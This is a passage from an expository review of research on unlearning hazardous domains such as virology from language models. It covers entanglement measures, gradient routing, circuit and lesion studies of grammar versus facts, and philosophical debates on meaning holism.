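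Earlier experiments varied the images or the algorithm instead. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, kept the model fixed and chose sets of 3,000 images that differed in how entangled they were with the rest of the training data. Every unlearning algorithm did worse on the more entangled sets, but the images in those sets could have been harder to unlearn for other reasons. Sondej and Yang changed the algorithm, as did Das and Roy (2026) in *Where, What, and How to Forget*. When Das and Roy restricted their changes to directions not used by the abilities they wanted to keep, the model retained 95.7% of its general ability, compared with 94.8% without the restriction, at a similar level of forgetting.

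Accepting entanglement as the cause just because it is plausible would be risky. Many researchers also expected unlearning to work better when it targeted the parameters where a fact seemed to be stored, but according to *LACUNA* (2026), controlled experiments found no causal relation between targeting those parameters and better unlearning.

### Measuring entanglement

Researchers usually estimate entanglement from a model's internal activity, which they treat as a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Each text or image gives one point, so a domain forms a cloud of points. Zhao and colleagues compare the size of the two clouds with the distance between them:

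entanglement score = (spread of retain cloud + spread of forget cloud) ÷ ½(a² + b²)

The spread of a cloud is the average squared distance of its points from its own center. *a* and *b* are the distances from the two clouds' centers to the center of all the data. If both spreads are 1 and both distances are 0.5, the score is 8. If both distances double to 1, the score falls to 2. A high score means the clouds are wide and close together.

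Das and Roy instead find the main directions in which a model's activity differs between hazardous questions and similar harmless ones, then measure how much these overlap with the main directions for general abilities. The overlap is 0 if the two sets of directions are perpendicular and 1 if the hazardous directions lie entirely within the general ones. In three models with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, the overlap ranged from 0.19 to 0.32 for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Two random sets of eight directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions would overlap by only about 0.002, so these domains share structure with general abilities, though most of each domain's structure is not shared.

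The word "entanglement" can also refer to connections among the forgotten facts. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) found that models recalled a fact more easily if it had strong connections to others in the forget set, but after a form of gradient ascent, those well-connected facts were the least likely to survive. This kind of entanglement differs from sharing structure with the retain domain, so these findings provide little evidence about collateral damage.

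### Giving biology its own parameters

Gradient routing offers a way to control entanglement. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced it in *Gradient Routing* (2024) to control where in a network a model learns something. During training, the model makes predictions in a forward pass, and a backward pass then computes a gradient (the correction for each parameter). Gradient routing blocks or reweights some of these corrections, depending on the text they come from.

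Cloud and colleagues tried this on virology in a model with 700 million parameters. They sent the corrections for 20 words and word pieces, such as "influenza" and "vaccine", to a small region of the network, then deleted the region. The loss on ordinary web text rose from 2.93 to 4.86, a larger increase than on virology text. Evidently the rest of the model had come to rely on the region to predict ordinary text. A short period of further training on web text repaired most of the damage, but virology remained more impaired, even after the researchers retrained the model on two virology texts.

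Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a variant called selective gradient masking, or SGTM, which trains the rest of the model to manage without the region. They used it to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. In each layer they reserved one of 32 attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and 64 of 4,096 units in the part of the layer that processes each token separately. What happens in training depends on the label of the text:

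| Text | Forward pass | Backward pass | Parameters that learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled as biology | Uses all parameters | Sets corrections to all other parameters to zero | Biology parameters only |
| Labeled as other | Sets biology parameters to zero | Ordinary | All other parameters |
| Unlabeled | Uses all parameters | Ordinary | Both |

Shilov and colleagues treated only 10% of the articles outside biology as labeled and the rest as unlabeled. After training, they permanently set the biology parameters to zero.

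An unlabeled article on medicine may contain a lot of biology, and nothing in the procedure forces the model to store it in the reserved parameters. Much of it ends up there anyway, an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. They suggest that the labeled articles first build useful biology features in the reserved parameters. These features are also active when the model processes unlabeled biology, where they improve its predictions. Better predictions lead to smaller corrections, so training stores less of the same biology in the other parameters. For example, if the biology parameters have already raised the probability of *mitochondria* from 0.1 to 0.8, the correction to that word's score falls from 0.9 to 0.2.

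Cloud and colleagues found an early sign of absorption when they routed only the word *California* to one dimension of a model's activity, and *Oregon*, *Texas* and *Sacramento* became associated with that dimension too. Shilov and colleagues tested the effect more directly in a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with some parameters reserved for Spanish. Unlabeled Spanish text changed the Spanish parameters much more, relative to their size, than the other parameters. In one run, 144 million Spanish tokens were unlabeled, but after the Spanish parameters were deleted, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% as many.

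### What separation costs

Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with two filters on the Wikipedia data. The weak filter removed articles labeled as biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. The strict filter also removed medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. The table gives each model's compute penalty, which is how much less compute an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. A penalty of 95% corresponds to a 20-fold slowdown.

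| Test text | SGTM | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 99% | 95–96% | 95–96% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 38% | 7% | 67% |
| General subjects | 5% | −10% | −15% |

At any given loss on general subjects, SGTM left the model with a higher loss on biology than either filter did. The advantage is fairly small because both filters already removed nearly all the biology by this measure. The filters also improved general performance, because Shilov and colleagues trained every model for the same number of steps and the filtered models used more of those steps on general text.

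The loss of training text and parameters explains SGTM's 5% penalty on general subjects (6% elsewhere in the same paper) more simply than damage to language does. The parameters that remain after deletion learned nothing from the labeled biology articles, which made up 3.7% of the text. Deletion also removed about 1.7% of the model's parameters. Compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, so these two losses alone would produce a penalty of about 5% (0.963 × 0.983 = 0.947).

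The penalty was larger in the adjacent subjects. The weak filter's 7% penalty suggests that biology articles help a model learn medicine and chemistry. SGTM's penalty was over five times as large, even though the model trained on all the medical articles. Absorption probably explains much of the difference, since it would have moved some of the biology in those articles into the parameters that Shilov and colleagues deleted.

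Separation also made biology harder to learn. Before deletion, the SGTM model had a compute penalty of 85% on biology, so it predicted biology only about as well as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the compute. Shilov and colleagues then reserved more units for biology and let its texts update some shared parameters, including the embeddings, which represent tokens. The penalty before deletion fell to 30%, but the penalty after deletion also fell, to 88%. The extra units may account for part of the improvement, but biology still seems much easier to learn when its texts can update shared parameters. We would expect this if learning a subject also means adjusting how one uses ordinary words.

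### Unlearning biology from more and less entangled models

Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, trained six models that kept biology separate to different degrees. They then applied the same unlearning methods to each model, rather than deleting its biology parameters. All six had 254 million parameters and learned from the same Wikipedia text. One had only ordinary training, while the others used SGTM for the last 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of their training steps, or for all of them.

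To check that this had worked, Wybitul and colleagues averaged each model's final-layer activity over each passage, which gave one point per passage, and compared the clouds of points for different subjects. They used Zhao and colleagues' score and two other measures. Maximum mean discrepancy transforms the points and then compares the centers of the clouds. The transformation makes the measure sensitive to differences in the clouds' shape as well. The sliced Wasserstein distance projects both clouds onto random lines and calculates how far the points of one would have to move along those lines to match the other.

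By all three measures, biology moved away from the other subjects as the share of SGTM training increased. The biggest change came between 40% and 60%, dividing the models into three that were more entangled and three that were less. Biology separated from the adjacent subjects about two-thirds as much as it did from the rest. Although SGTM had treated the adjacent subjects and the rest alike, they also separated from each other, but only a quarter to a third as much. Wybitul and colleagues suspect absorption here too, because medical and chemical articles contain unlabeled biology.

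Wybitul and colleagues then used three methods to make the models unlearn biology. Weighted gradient ascent is a version of GradDiff that gives less weight to tokens to which the model already assigns low probability. Weight divergence regularization trains on retained text while pushing the parameters as far as possible from their original values, and never uses the biology text. RMU scrambles the model's internal activity on the texts to be forgotten. They compared the models when the loss on biology had risen by 0.4 nats, which increases perplexity by about 49%.

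| Unlearning method | Damage to retained text, most entangled model compared with least entangled models | Damage to adjacent text, same comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times as much | About 4 times as much |
| RMU | About 4 times as much | No clear order |
| Weight divergence regularization | About 1.3 times as much | Slightly more |

Under weighted gradient ascent, loss on retained text rose about a quarter as much in the well-separated models as in the ordinary model. The results split into the same two groups as the entanglement measures, with the break between 40% and 60%. This makes it more likely that entanglement, or something that changes along with it, was responsible for the damage.

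The evidence from the other two methods is weaker. With weight divergence regularization, the average results followed the expected order, but their error ranges overlapped. RMU's fourfold difference on retained text is between two very small amounts of harm. The model with 20% SGTM training belonged to the more entangled group but did about as well under RMU as the less entangled one. RMU's effects on adjacent text showed no clear order, but that may only be because they were too small to rank.

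The gradient ascent results on adjacent subjects matter more in practice. None of the methods trained on medicine, chemistry or environmental articles to protect them, and the damage was greater on adjacent text than on other retained text. Separation still reduced the damage by a factor of about four, so a developer may be able to protect neighboring subjects without first listing everything in them worth keeping.

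### Other differences between the six models

This is the best evidence so far that entanglement causes collateral damage, because the data and unlearning methods stayed the same while the models changed. It isn't conclusive, because SGTM changes more than entanglement. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that other properties of the models may have changed too.

One likely candidate is how well each model knew biology before unlearning. Shilov and colleagues' model learned biology poorly under full SGTM training, and the model with 100% SGTM training probably did too. Wybitul and colleagues measured each model's increase in loss from its own starting point, but how hard it is to raise the loss by 0.4 may depend on how well the model knows biology. Comparing models with equal biology loss before unlearning would settle this. Wybitul and colleagues also repeated each unlearning run five times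 but trained only one model at each setting, so the error ranges don't include chance differences between training runs.

Even with these doubts, the experiment suggests that entanglement depends partly on training, not only on the subject. Models trained on the same articles differed greatly in how much biology overlapped with everything else, depending on how training distributed the corrections. Still, training may not be able to remove all of the entanglement. Cloud and colleagues note that removing an ability may necessarily harm others entangled with it, and that their method can at best make the trade-off more efficient. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* also warns that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly.

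### How much of the shared structure is language

Wybitul and colleagues measured damage only as loss, which combines facts, vocabulary and grammar. Their entanglement measures have a similar limitation. An average over a whole passage mostly reflects its topic, so biology and history could form clusters far apart even if the model used the same parameters for verb agreement in both. SGTM would encourage this arrangement because the biology parameters always work together with the rest of the model, so training doesn't have to encode English grammar in them again. The less entangled models may therefore have separated biological knowledge from other knowledge while still using shared parameters for grammar.

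Later work on a related method supports this interpretation. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) adds a small removable module for each sensitive domain to a large core that is active for all text. Removing a module left performance on general text close to normal. The paper compares this design with DEMix, an older one that has a module for each domain but no shared core. DEMix performed poorly when some domains had little text, because each module had to learn basic language structure for itself. In a sample story, a DEMix module trained on only one topic produced the ungrammatical phrase "the object seemed to real".

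The amount of shared language also affects how we should interpret results from small models. In one of Roland and colleagues' experiments, a 26-million-parameter model that had never trained on stories about deadlines still predicted them as well as an ordinary model did 65% of the way through training. The gap on removed domains widened as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Roland and colleagues speculate that small models improve on any subject mostly by learning general features of language, while larger ones learn more about the subject itself. If so, ordinary English may make up a larger share of what biology has in common with other text in a 254-million-parameter model than in a larger one, and the fourfold difference might not hold in models as large as current commercial ones.

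A grammar test on Wybitul and colleagues' six models would help distinguish damage to shared grammar from damage to shared knowledge. If unlearning damages shared grammar, then among models that have forgotten the same amount, the most entangled one should lose the most accuracy on minimal pairs. If it damages only shared knowledge, all six should stay accurate on minimal pairs and differ mainly on facts and technical words.

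Roland and colleagues' analysis of individual tokens comes closest to such a test. They deleted the virology module from a model and examined a sentence about how the herpes virus HSV-1 lies dormant, along with similar sentences for cybersecurity and nuclear physics. Loss rose mainly on a few technical tokens. They chose these sentences as illustrations, so we can't tell how typical they are, but the pattern is what we would expect if the module held the subject's vocabulary and facts while the core held the grammar.

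## Are grammar and world knowledge handled by separate parts of a model?

Roland and colleagues had to build a removable module to keep facts about virology separate from the grammar that all texts share. Ordinary models have no such built-in division, but one could still form during training. If it does, removing facts might not damage the model's grammar.

### Comparing circuits

A language model consists mostly of multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each token separately, and attention heads. These components pass their output to components in later layers. A *circuit* is the smallest set of connections between components that can do a particular task nearly as well as the whole model, generally no more than 5% of the model's connections.

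In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) looked for circuits using pairs of inputs. For subject–verb agreement, one input was "The keys on the cabinet", which calls for *are*, and the other was "The key on the cabinet", which calls for *is*. They ran the model on the first input but replaced the signals on all connections outside the proposed circuit with signals from the second. If the circuit contains everything that matters, the model should still prefer *are*. Its *faithfulness* measures how much of the preference survives:

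faithfulness = (circuit's score − score on second input) ÷ (full model's score − score on second input)

The score here is the probability of plural verbs minus the probability of singular ones. Suppose the full model scores 0.8 on the first input and −0.7 on the second, and the circuit scores 0.6. The circuit's faithfulness is then 1.3 ÷ 1.5, or about 0.87. Hanna and colleagues ranked connections by their estimated importance and added them until faithfulness reached at least 0.85.

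There are two ways to compare the circuits for different tasks. *Overlap* is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. For example, two circuits of 1,000 connections that share 200 have an overlap of 200 ÷ 1,800, or 0.11. *Cross-task faithfulness* measures how well the circuit for one task performs another task.

Hanna and colleagues studied five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The five formal tasks included agreement, choosing between *never* and *ever*, and forming plurals of invented nouns such as *trult*. The five functional tasks included naming a country's capital and remembering which object is in which box.

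| Tasks compared | Median overlap | Median cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One formal and one functional task | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the direction |

The overlaps between circuits provide little support for a separate grammar module. Formal circuits shared few connections with functional ones, but they shared hardly more with one another. In the human brain, by contrast, a single network responds to both syntax and word meaning. Nearly all the overlaps between the model's circuits were still larger than expected by chance. Every circuit included all of the model's MLPs, but excluding the connections common to every circuit lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10.

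Cross-task faithfulness shows a clearer division. Formal circuits could perform other formal tasks slightly, but functional tasks hardly at all. When Hanna and colleagues grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, all five formal tasks fell into one cluster. They consider faithfulness a valid measure alongside overlap because it reflects how much each connection matters to the task. However, a circuit can also score well by leaving out connections that work against the task. Faithfulness between formal tasks was also low, with a median of 0.11, so a typical formal circuit recovers only about a tenth of the model's performance on another formal task.

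Completing "Roses are a type of" with *flower* was the hardest task to place. Hanna and colleagues count it as formal because it tests word meaning. It grouped with the formal tasks when measured by cross-task faithfulness, but with tasks such as tracking objects in boxes when measured by overlap. Usage-based linguists would expect this ambiguity, because being a flower is both part of the meaning of "rose" and a fact about roses. Circuit size may also have contributed to the overlap result, since the measure favors pairs of similar size and this circuit, like those for tracking objects, was one of the largest.

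In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) used arithmetic to test whether circuits differ just because tasks use different words. In the five models they studied, the circuit for calculating "2 * 1 + 3" was similar to the one for "two times one plus three", although the inputs have no words in common. The models used a different circuit when they only had to spell out the same expression. They also used different circuits for finding the structure of a short sentence and for finding which part of a sum to calculate first, although these problems are similar. The circuit evidently depends more on the task than on the vocabulary or syntax of the input. However, arithmetic is an easy case for separation because it needs so little language, whereas answering a question about viruses requires words whose meanings are partly virology.

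Formal and functional abilities also develop at different times. According to *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026), one model began to produce well-formed prose between 5 billion and 13 billion tokens into training. Its scores on mathematics, world knowledge and common sense did not show the same transition. This difference in timing doesn't require separate parts, because common sentence patterns appear in every training document and most facts appear in very few.

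### Units that agreement shares

Circuits for different formal tasks had little in common, but some kinds of grammar are more closely related than others. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters on all 67 sets of sentence pairs in BLiMP. For each set, they found the 1% of a model's units (the individual numbers that make up its internal activity) that differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

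When the researchers split a set of sentences in half and searched each half separately, 63–95% of the units they found were the same. Setting a pattern's units to zero lowered accuracy on that pattern by an average of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for the same number of random units. The effect of zeroing a pattern's units varied widely between models, from 20.9 points in Gemma to 0.8 in DeepSeek's model.

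English has agreement between subjects and verbs ("the dogs bark"), between determiners and nouns ("these dogs"), and between pronouns such as *herself* and the nouns they refer to. Each type shared 15–23% of its units with the other types, but only 6–8% with the rest of grammar. Two random sets would share about 1%. The models apparently learned something about agreement that applies to several constructions. Agreement units also overlapped across languages, and in a comparison of 57 languages, those with more similar syntax shared more of these units.

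Kryvosheieva and colleagues found no general syntax units, since no unit in any model was among the top 1% for all 67 grammatical patterns. In some traditional categories, such as quantifiers, even patterns within the same category shared almost no units. The models' syntax looks more like a collection of constructions than a single grammar, though the method could miss syntax that a model represents across many units.

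In a control experiment, Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced nouns or verbs in grammatical sentences with other words of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but left the sentences grammatical. The units that responded most to this change overlapped with the agreement units by 13.3%. The researchers note that this is less than the overlap between types of agreement, and conclude that agreement units respond mainly to syntax. But it is more than the 6–8% overlap between agreement and the rest of grammar. If separate units handled grammar and vocabulary, the agreement units should have overlapped more with the units for other grammar than with those that responded to a change of words.

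### Damaging a model's speech

Researchers can also damage part of a model and see what it can no longer do, much as neurologists study the abilities patients lose after a stroke. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for attention heads whose loss would make a model's output resemble the broken grammar of Broca's aphasia or the fluent but largely meaningless speech of Wernicke's aphasia. The researchers asked eleven models, from GPT-2 XL to Qwen3.5, to tell the story of Cinderella and explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

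To guide the search, the researchers trained a classifier on transcripts of people with and without aphasia who had done the same two tasks, and on examples of the garbled output that damaged models often produce. They disabled each head separately and ranked the heads by how much the resulting answer looked like the target type of aphasia. Then they added heads to the disabled set in that order until the classifier gave the target a probability above 0.5. Finally, they restored any heads they could without losing the effect.

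The search for lesions that cause aphasic speech succeeded in 54 of 66 attempts. It found a lesion that caused some kind of aphasia in every model on both tasks, but a Broca-like lesion in only 15 of 22 attempts and a Wernicke-like one in 17 of 22. Human experts agreed with the classifier on 90% of the answers they checked, which came from seven models. With 101 attention heads disabled, one Llama 2 model could produce only fragments such as "to tell a tale of Ct.." but still answered that it knew the story.

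The other results make it unlikely that grammar and meaning depend on different heads, although these success rates could suggest it. Broca-like and Wernicke-like lesions in the same model shared a median of 54% of the smaller lesion's heads, about three times the overlap expected by chance. On new prompts, only 1 of 184 answers showed the intended type of aphasia. The search had found heads whose lesioning made one particular answer resemble Broca's aphasia, which is much easier than finding the heads responsible for grammar.

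The lesions also reduced performance on knowledge questions. On two MMLU subjects, global facts and world history, the log probability of the correct answer fell by a median of 0.89 nats, so its probability dropped to about 41% of its original value. The lesions may have removed facts or made the models worse at processing the questions.

The researchers also produced aphasic speech without disabling any part of the model. They measured the average difference between a model's activity on patients' transcripts and on healthy speakers' transcripts, then added that difference to the model's activity as it wrote. The classifier detected the intended type of aphasia in 67 of 153 answers to new prompts, compared with 1 of 139 for lesions in the same models. A model can therefore produce aphasic output while all its parts still work, which is another reason not to treat such output as proof of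 a damaged grammar module.

In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) set some or all of the weights in one component of one layer to zero, in five models with about a billion parameters each, without searching for any particular type of aphasia. They had another model check 112,426 outputs for symptoms of aphasia. All the symptoms on their list appeared, but mostly in different proportions from those in human patients. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) reports a closer match on a narrower task. Damaged models reproduced the mix of errors that individual stroke survivors made when naming pictures, except that the models substituted similar-sounding words far less often.

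In Roll and colleagues' models, damage to MLPs led more often to vague, repetitive or irrelevant text, while damage to attention disproportionately harmed fluency and word forms. The difference was real but small, averaging less than three percentage points for any one symptom. Damage to early layers disproportionately caused syntactic and semantic problems together, which doesn't suggest that models handle grammar and meaning in separate places. In a 7-billion-parameter model, damaging a single layer caused no detectable symptoms, so larger models seem to have more redundancy.

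### Removing what few texts use

Lesions to attention heads damaged language and knowledge together. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, separated abilities more successfully by considering how widely a model uses each part of its weights. *Curvature* is how sharply the loss rises when the weights change in a particular direction. For a memorized passage, the loss rises sharply in some directions, but these differ from passage to passage. Averaged over many texts, they look flat, while directions that matter for many texts remain curved.

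Merullo and colleagues divided some MLP weights in three layers of a 7-billion-parameter model into components. They kept the components with the highest curvature, which together made up 60% of the total, and deleted the rest. They then compared the model's accuracy before and after the edit.

| Ability | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering from a supplied text | 93–99% |
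| Recalling facts | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized passages | 3–16% |

In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original, but then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. It could still follow the problem but had become worse at the calculation. Accuracy fell most on rare kinds of fact. It dropped by 78% relative to the original for naming a company's chief executive, but barely changed for naming a country's largest city.

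This separation is based on degree of use, which fits Joan Bybee's emphasis on how often and how widely speakers use a pattern. Common grammar should depend on the widely shared directions that the edit preserved. Merullo and colleagues did not test grammar, but they printed 20 text samples from each method. They noticed dropped function words or incoherence in two samples from a simpler way of trimming the weights, and in none from the curvature edit.

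Even so, the edit made the model worse at general prediction. Perplexity on a broad collection of text rose from 19.04 to 22.84, an increase of about 0.18 nats in the average loss per token. Some of that increase probably reflects lost facts and names, but we can't tell from the average how much of it fell on ordinary words.

### When memorized text is ordinary English

Some memorized material is harder to separate from general ability. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) trained small models on 20,000 simple stories and another 100 stories repeated 128 times, so that the models memorized the repeated ones. For comparison, they trained other models on 100 repeated stories with strings of random tokens attached. They then tried to find and disable the neurons responsible for the memorized text.

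Removing memorized stories damaged the model's predictions on new stories more than removing memorized random strings did. The stories consist of ordinary words and sentence patterns, so a model can memorize them partly by adjusting what it already uses for other stories, which it can't do with random strings. Ghosal and colleagues also proved that, in a simplified two-layer network, gradient descent does not find a solution that keeps memorization separate, even when one exists.

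Forcing the separation didn't work either. Ghosal and colleagues let the repeated stories update only one group of neurons, the memorization neurons, and let all other text update only the rest. The model learned more slowly because most of its neurons could not learn from the repeated stories. Removing the memorization neurons also did more harm the longer the model had trained, because the other neurons had come to depend on them. Selective gradient masking is one way to reduce that dependence.

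Memorization sinks reduce the dependence differently. In the small models, 70% of the MLP neurons were active for every text, and the other 30% formed a pool. Each text activated its own fixed selection of pool neurons whenever it appeared. Patterns that many stories share build up in the neurons that are always active. Other stories tend to overwrite the details of any one story there, but those details survive in pool neurons because fewer stories use each one.

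Deleting the pool left the model about as good at predicting new stories as an ordinary model. Its loss on the memorized stories rose from near zero to about two-thirds of the loss of a model that had not memorized them. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, the method closed at least half of the gap in loss between memorized and unseen stories. Entanglement therefore depends partly on how developers train a model, as it did for biology. But these experiments concern exact wording, and a model could lose the wording of every virology paper in its training data and still retain a lot of knowledge about virology.

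### A memory for names and phrases

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has built a model with a separate memory, called Engram, for short, fixed sequences of words (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026, *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*). At two layers, the model uses the last two or three tokens to look up learned entries in a large table. A gate then compares the entries with the context to determine how much of them to add to the model's activity. An ordinary model needs several layers to work out that "Diana, Princess of Wales" refers to one person, whereas Engram can look up parts of the phrase directly.

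The main model had 26.7 billion parameters, 5.7 billion of them in the memory. When Cheng and colleagues switched the memory off after training, the model kept 81–93% of its performance on reading comprehension but only 29–44% on factual tests, with the largest loss on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. This is the sharpest separation of facts from language in any of these experiments.

Switching off the model's memory probably exaggerates the difference between factual knowledge and reading comprehension. The model had always trained with its memory, so switching it off also disrupted computations that relied on its output. Cheng and colleagues therefore concentrated on these two extremes, where they considered the results clearest. Some of the reading tests are also multiple-choice, so a model can keep a good part of its score by guessing, which earns almost nothing on TriviaQA.

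The gate on the memory table opened strongly at the end of names such as "Alexander the Great", but also at the end of formulaic phrases such as "By the way". The model used the same table for both, presumably because both are fixed sequences that it can recognize from a few words. A traditional linguist would separate them, putting the phrase in the lexicon and the facts about Alexander in an encyclopedia. The model's storage is closer to what usage-based linguists describe, in which people remember frequent phrases whole. Deleting the table would therefore remove some language along with the facts.

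### How well the usage-based view fits

Usage-based linguists deny that there is a boundary between lexicon and grammar, but their view is compatible with models partly separating language from facts. A model could store a construction such as "the Xer, the Yer" together with words like *banana* and keep the names of company executives somewhere else. The evidence against a grammar module is fairly good. Different formal tasks use mostly different circuits, agreement has more in common with vocabulary changes than with most other grammar, and Engram stores idioms alongside names.

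The evidence counts more strongly against the claim that word meaning has no boundary with knowledge of the world. If understanding a word required everything a speaker knows about its subject, a model that lost more than half of its factual performance should have had serious trouble reading. The evidence is compatible with a weaker version of the claim, in which some knowledge is more central to a word than the rest. Reading tests supply most of the facts a reader needs, and the model evidently still knew enough about common words to use them. Nobody has reported whether it could still use rare technical words.

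Agreement poses another difficulty for the usage-based view. The same units respond to "these dogs", "the dogs bark" and the choice of *herself*, which are quite different constructions. Generative linguists would expect this if agreement is a single operation. Usage-based linguists can answer that speakers form a more general pattern from what the constructions have in common, and Kryvosheieva and colleagues' finding that similar languages share more units is compatible with that. But the usage-based view did not predict which patterns would share units.

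The idea of "a single store" is too vague to predict how much two circuits should overlap. If usage-based linguists would accept both an overlap of 0.15 and one of 0.50 as evidence for their view, circuit comparisons can't test it. A more specific prediction is that patterns with more words and contexts in common should share more of the model. Researchers could test this by measuring how often BLiMP's 67 patterns occur with the same words in training text, then comparing those figures with the overlaps between the patterns' units.

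When a domain is removed, how widely the model uses something may matter more than whether it is classed as grammar or fact. The curvature edit harmed rare facts more than common ones, even though no one specified which subjects to target. Much of virology's technical vocabulary is also rare, as are the patterns that go with particular words, such as inoculating a dish *with* bacteria. The model may well store these words and patterns more like the name of a chief executive than like subject–verb agreement, in which case a method that removes the facts would tend to remove them too.

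## Is selective ignorance coherent?

How much damage removing a domain does depends partly on what developers mean by ignorance. They might want a model like one never trained on the domain's texts, one that only can't state the domain's facts, or one that can't work those facts out from its remaining knowledge. A model can meet one of these aims but not another.

### Three aims

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, give the example of an invented family. A model knows that Camila Flores's husband is Xavier Ross, that Wyatt Ross's father is Xavier Ross, and that Camila's child is Wyatt. Developers can stop it from stating the last fact, but anyone who gets the other two out of the model can work out the third. Wu and colleagues call this superficial unlearning. In *deep unlearning*, the target no longer follows from what the model retains,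 so developers must also remove the marriage or the identity of Wyatt's father. (Wyatt could be Xavier's child by someone else, but Wu and colleagues' rules treat the inference as certain.)

Now take a model trained on everything except the sentence "Camila's child is Wyatt". It meets a common standard in privacy research, that a model should resemble one trained without a particular person's data. But it fails the test of deep unlearning, because it has learned about the marriage and the father, which together imply the missing fact. No model can meet both standards here, because deep unlearning requires removing at least one of the two facts that the privacy standard leaves in place. Developers could resolve the conflict by adding the marriage to the forget domain, but the domain's boundary would then depend on what people can infer as well as on subject matter.

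A model that can't state a fact may also differ from one that never learned it, because suppressed knowledge can return after a little more training, as it did in Marosi and Antal's chess models.

### The web of belief

Some philosophers think the meaning of every word depends on beliefs about everything else, which implies that nobody can be ignorant of one domain and otherwise unchanged. The argument for this view begins with the distinction between analytic and synthetic sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* (2003) gives "Pediatricians are doctors" as an example of an analytic sentence, which is supposedly true because of what its words mean. "Pediatricians are rich" is synthetic, since its truth also depends on how much money pediatricians have.

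If the distinction between analytic and synthetic sentences holds, developers could remove the synthetic sentences about viruses and keep the analytic ones as part of English. But in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), the philosopher W. V. Quine denied that the two are fundamentally different. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine*, he argued that every attempt to define analyticity is circular. For example, we might say that a sentence is analytic if its truth depends only on synonyms, but explaining what makes two words synonyms seems to require the idea of analyticity.

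Quine and Joseph Ullian later described a person's beliefs as a web. As *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) summarizes their view, beliefs at the core of the web are harder to overturn than those at the edge, but new evidence could overturn any of them.

The dissertation *Meaning Holism* argues that if no special group of inferences fixes what a word means, then all the inferences involving the word do. It adds that inference connects every belief to every other, so the meaning of each word depends on the whole web of beliefs. On this view, a model that lost virology would no longer mean quite the same thing by *cell*, or even by *chair*.

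This argument proves too much, because it implies that what the model means by *chair* would also change if it learned yesterday's football results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Meaning Holism* lists both writers sympathetic to holism and critics of it who accept that it makes meanings unstable. If holism is true, two people never mean exactly the same thing by a word, because they never share all their beliefs, yet they talk to each other without much trouble. So the changes in meaning that holism predicts need not make anyone worse at English.

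Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore raised another objection in 1992. People understand new phrases because the meaning of a phrase comes from the meanings of its parts. Someone who knows the words *rattling* and *snake* can understand "rattling snake", but can't tell from those two words that rattling snakes are dangerous. That belief therefore can't be part of what the phrase means. If that is right, a model could lose the belief and still understand the phrase.

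Developers would be best served by molecularism, a compromise on which a word's meaning depends on only a small part of the web. Block's *Holism, Mental and Semantic* gives the example that *chase* might mean "try to catch". If molecularism is right, a developer could keep the few beliefs that matter to the word *virus* and remove the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* reports Fodor and Lepore's objection that this position is unstable, because once some inferences count toward meaning, it is hard to find a principled reason why the rest don't. The article adds that philosophers have become more optimistic in recent decades about making this distinction.

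Developers don't need a sharp line anyway, as long as some knowledge is more central to a word than the rest, as Langacker thought.

### Speakers who rely on experts

Most people know almost nothing about virology, metallurgy or maritime law, and their English is no worse for it. Hilary Putnam explained how they can still talk about such subjects. Putnam couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but when he said "elm", the word still referred to elms because other English speakers knew the difference. He called this the *division of linguistic labor*.

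The word "gold" works the same way. People who wear or sell gold need the word, but they can leave testing whether a ring is really gold to the few who know how. Putnam thought philosophers had treated words too much like hammers, which one person can use alone, when many are more like steamships, which need a crew.

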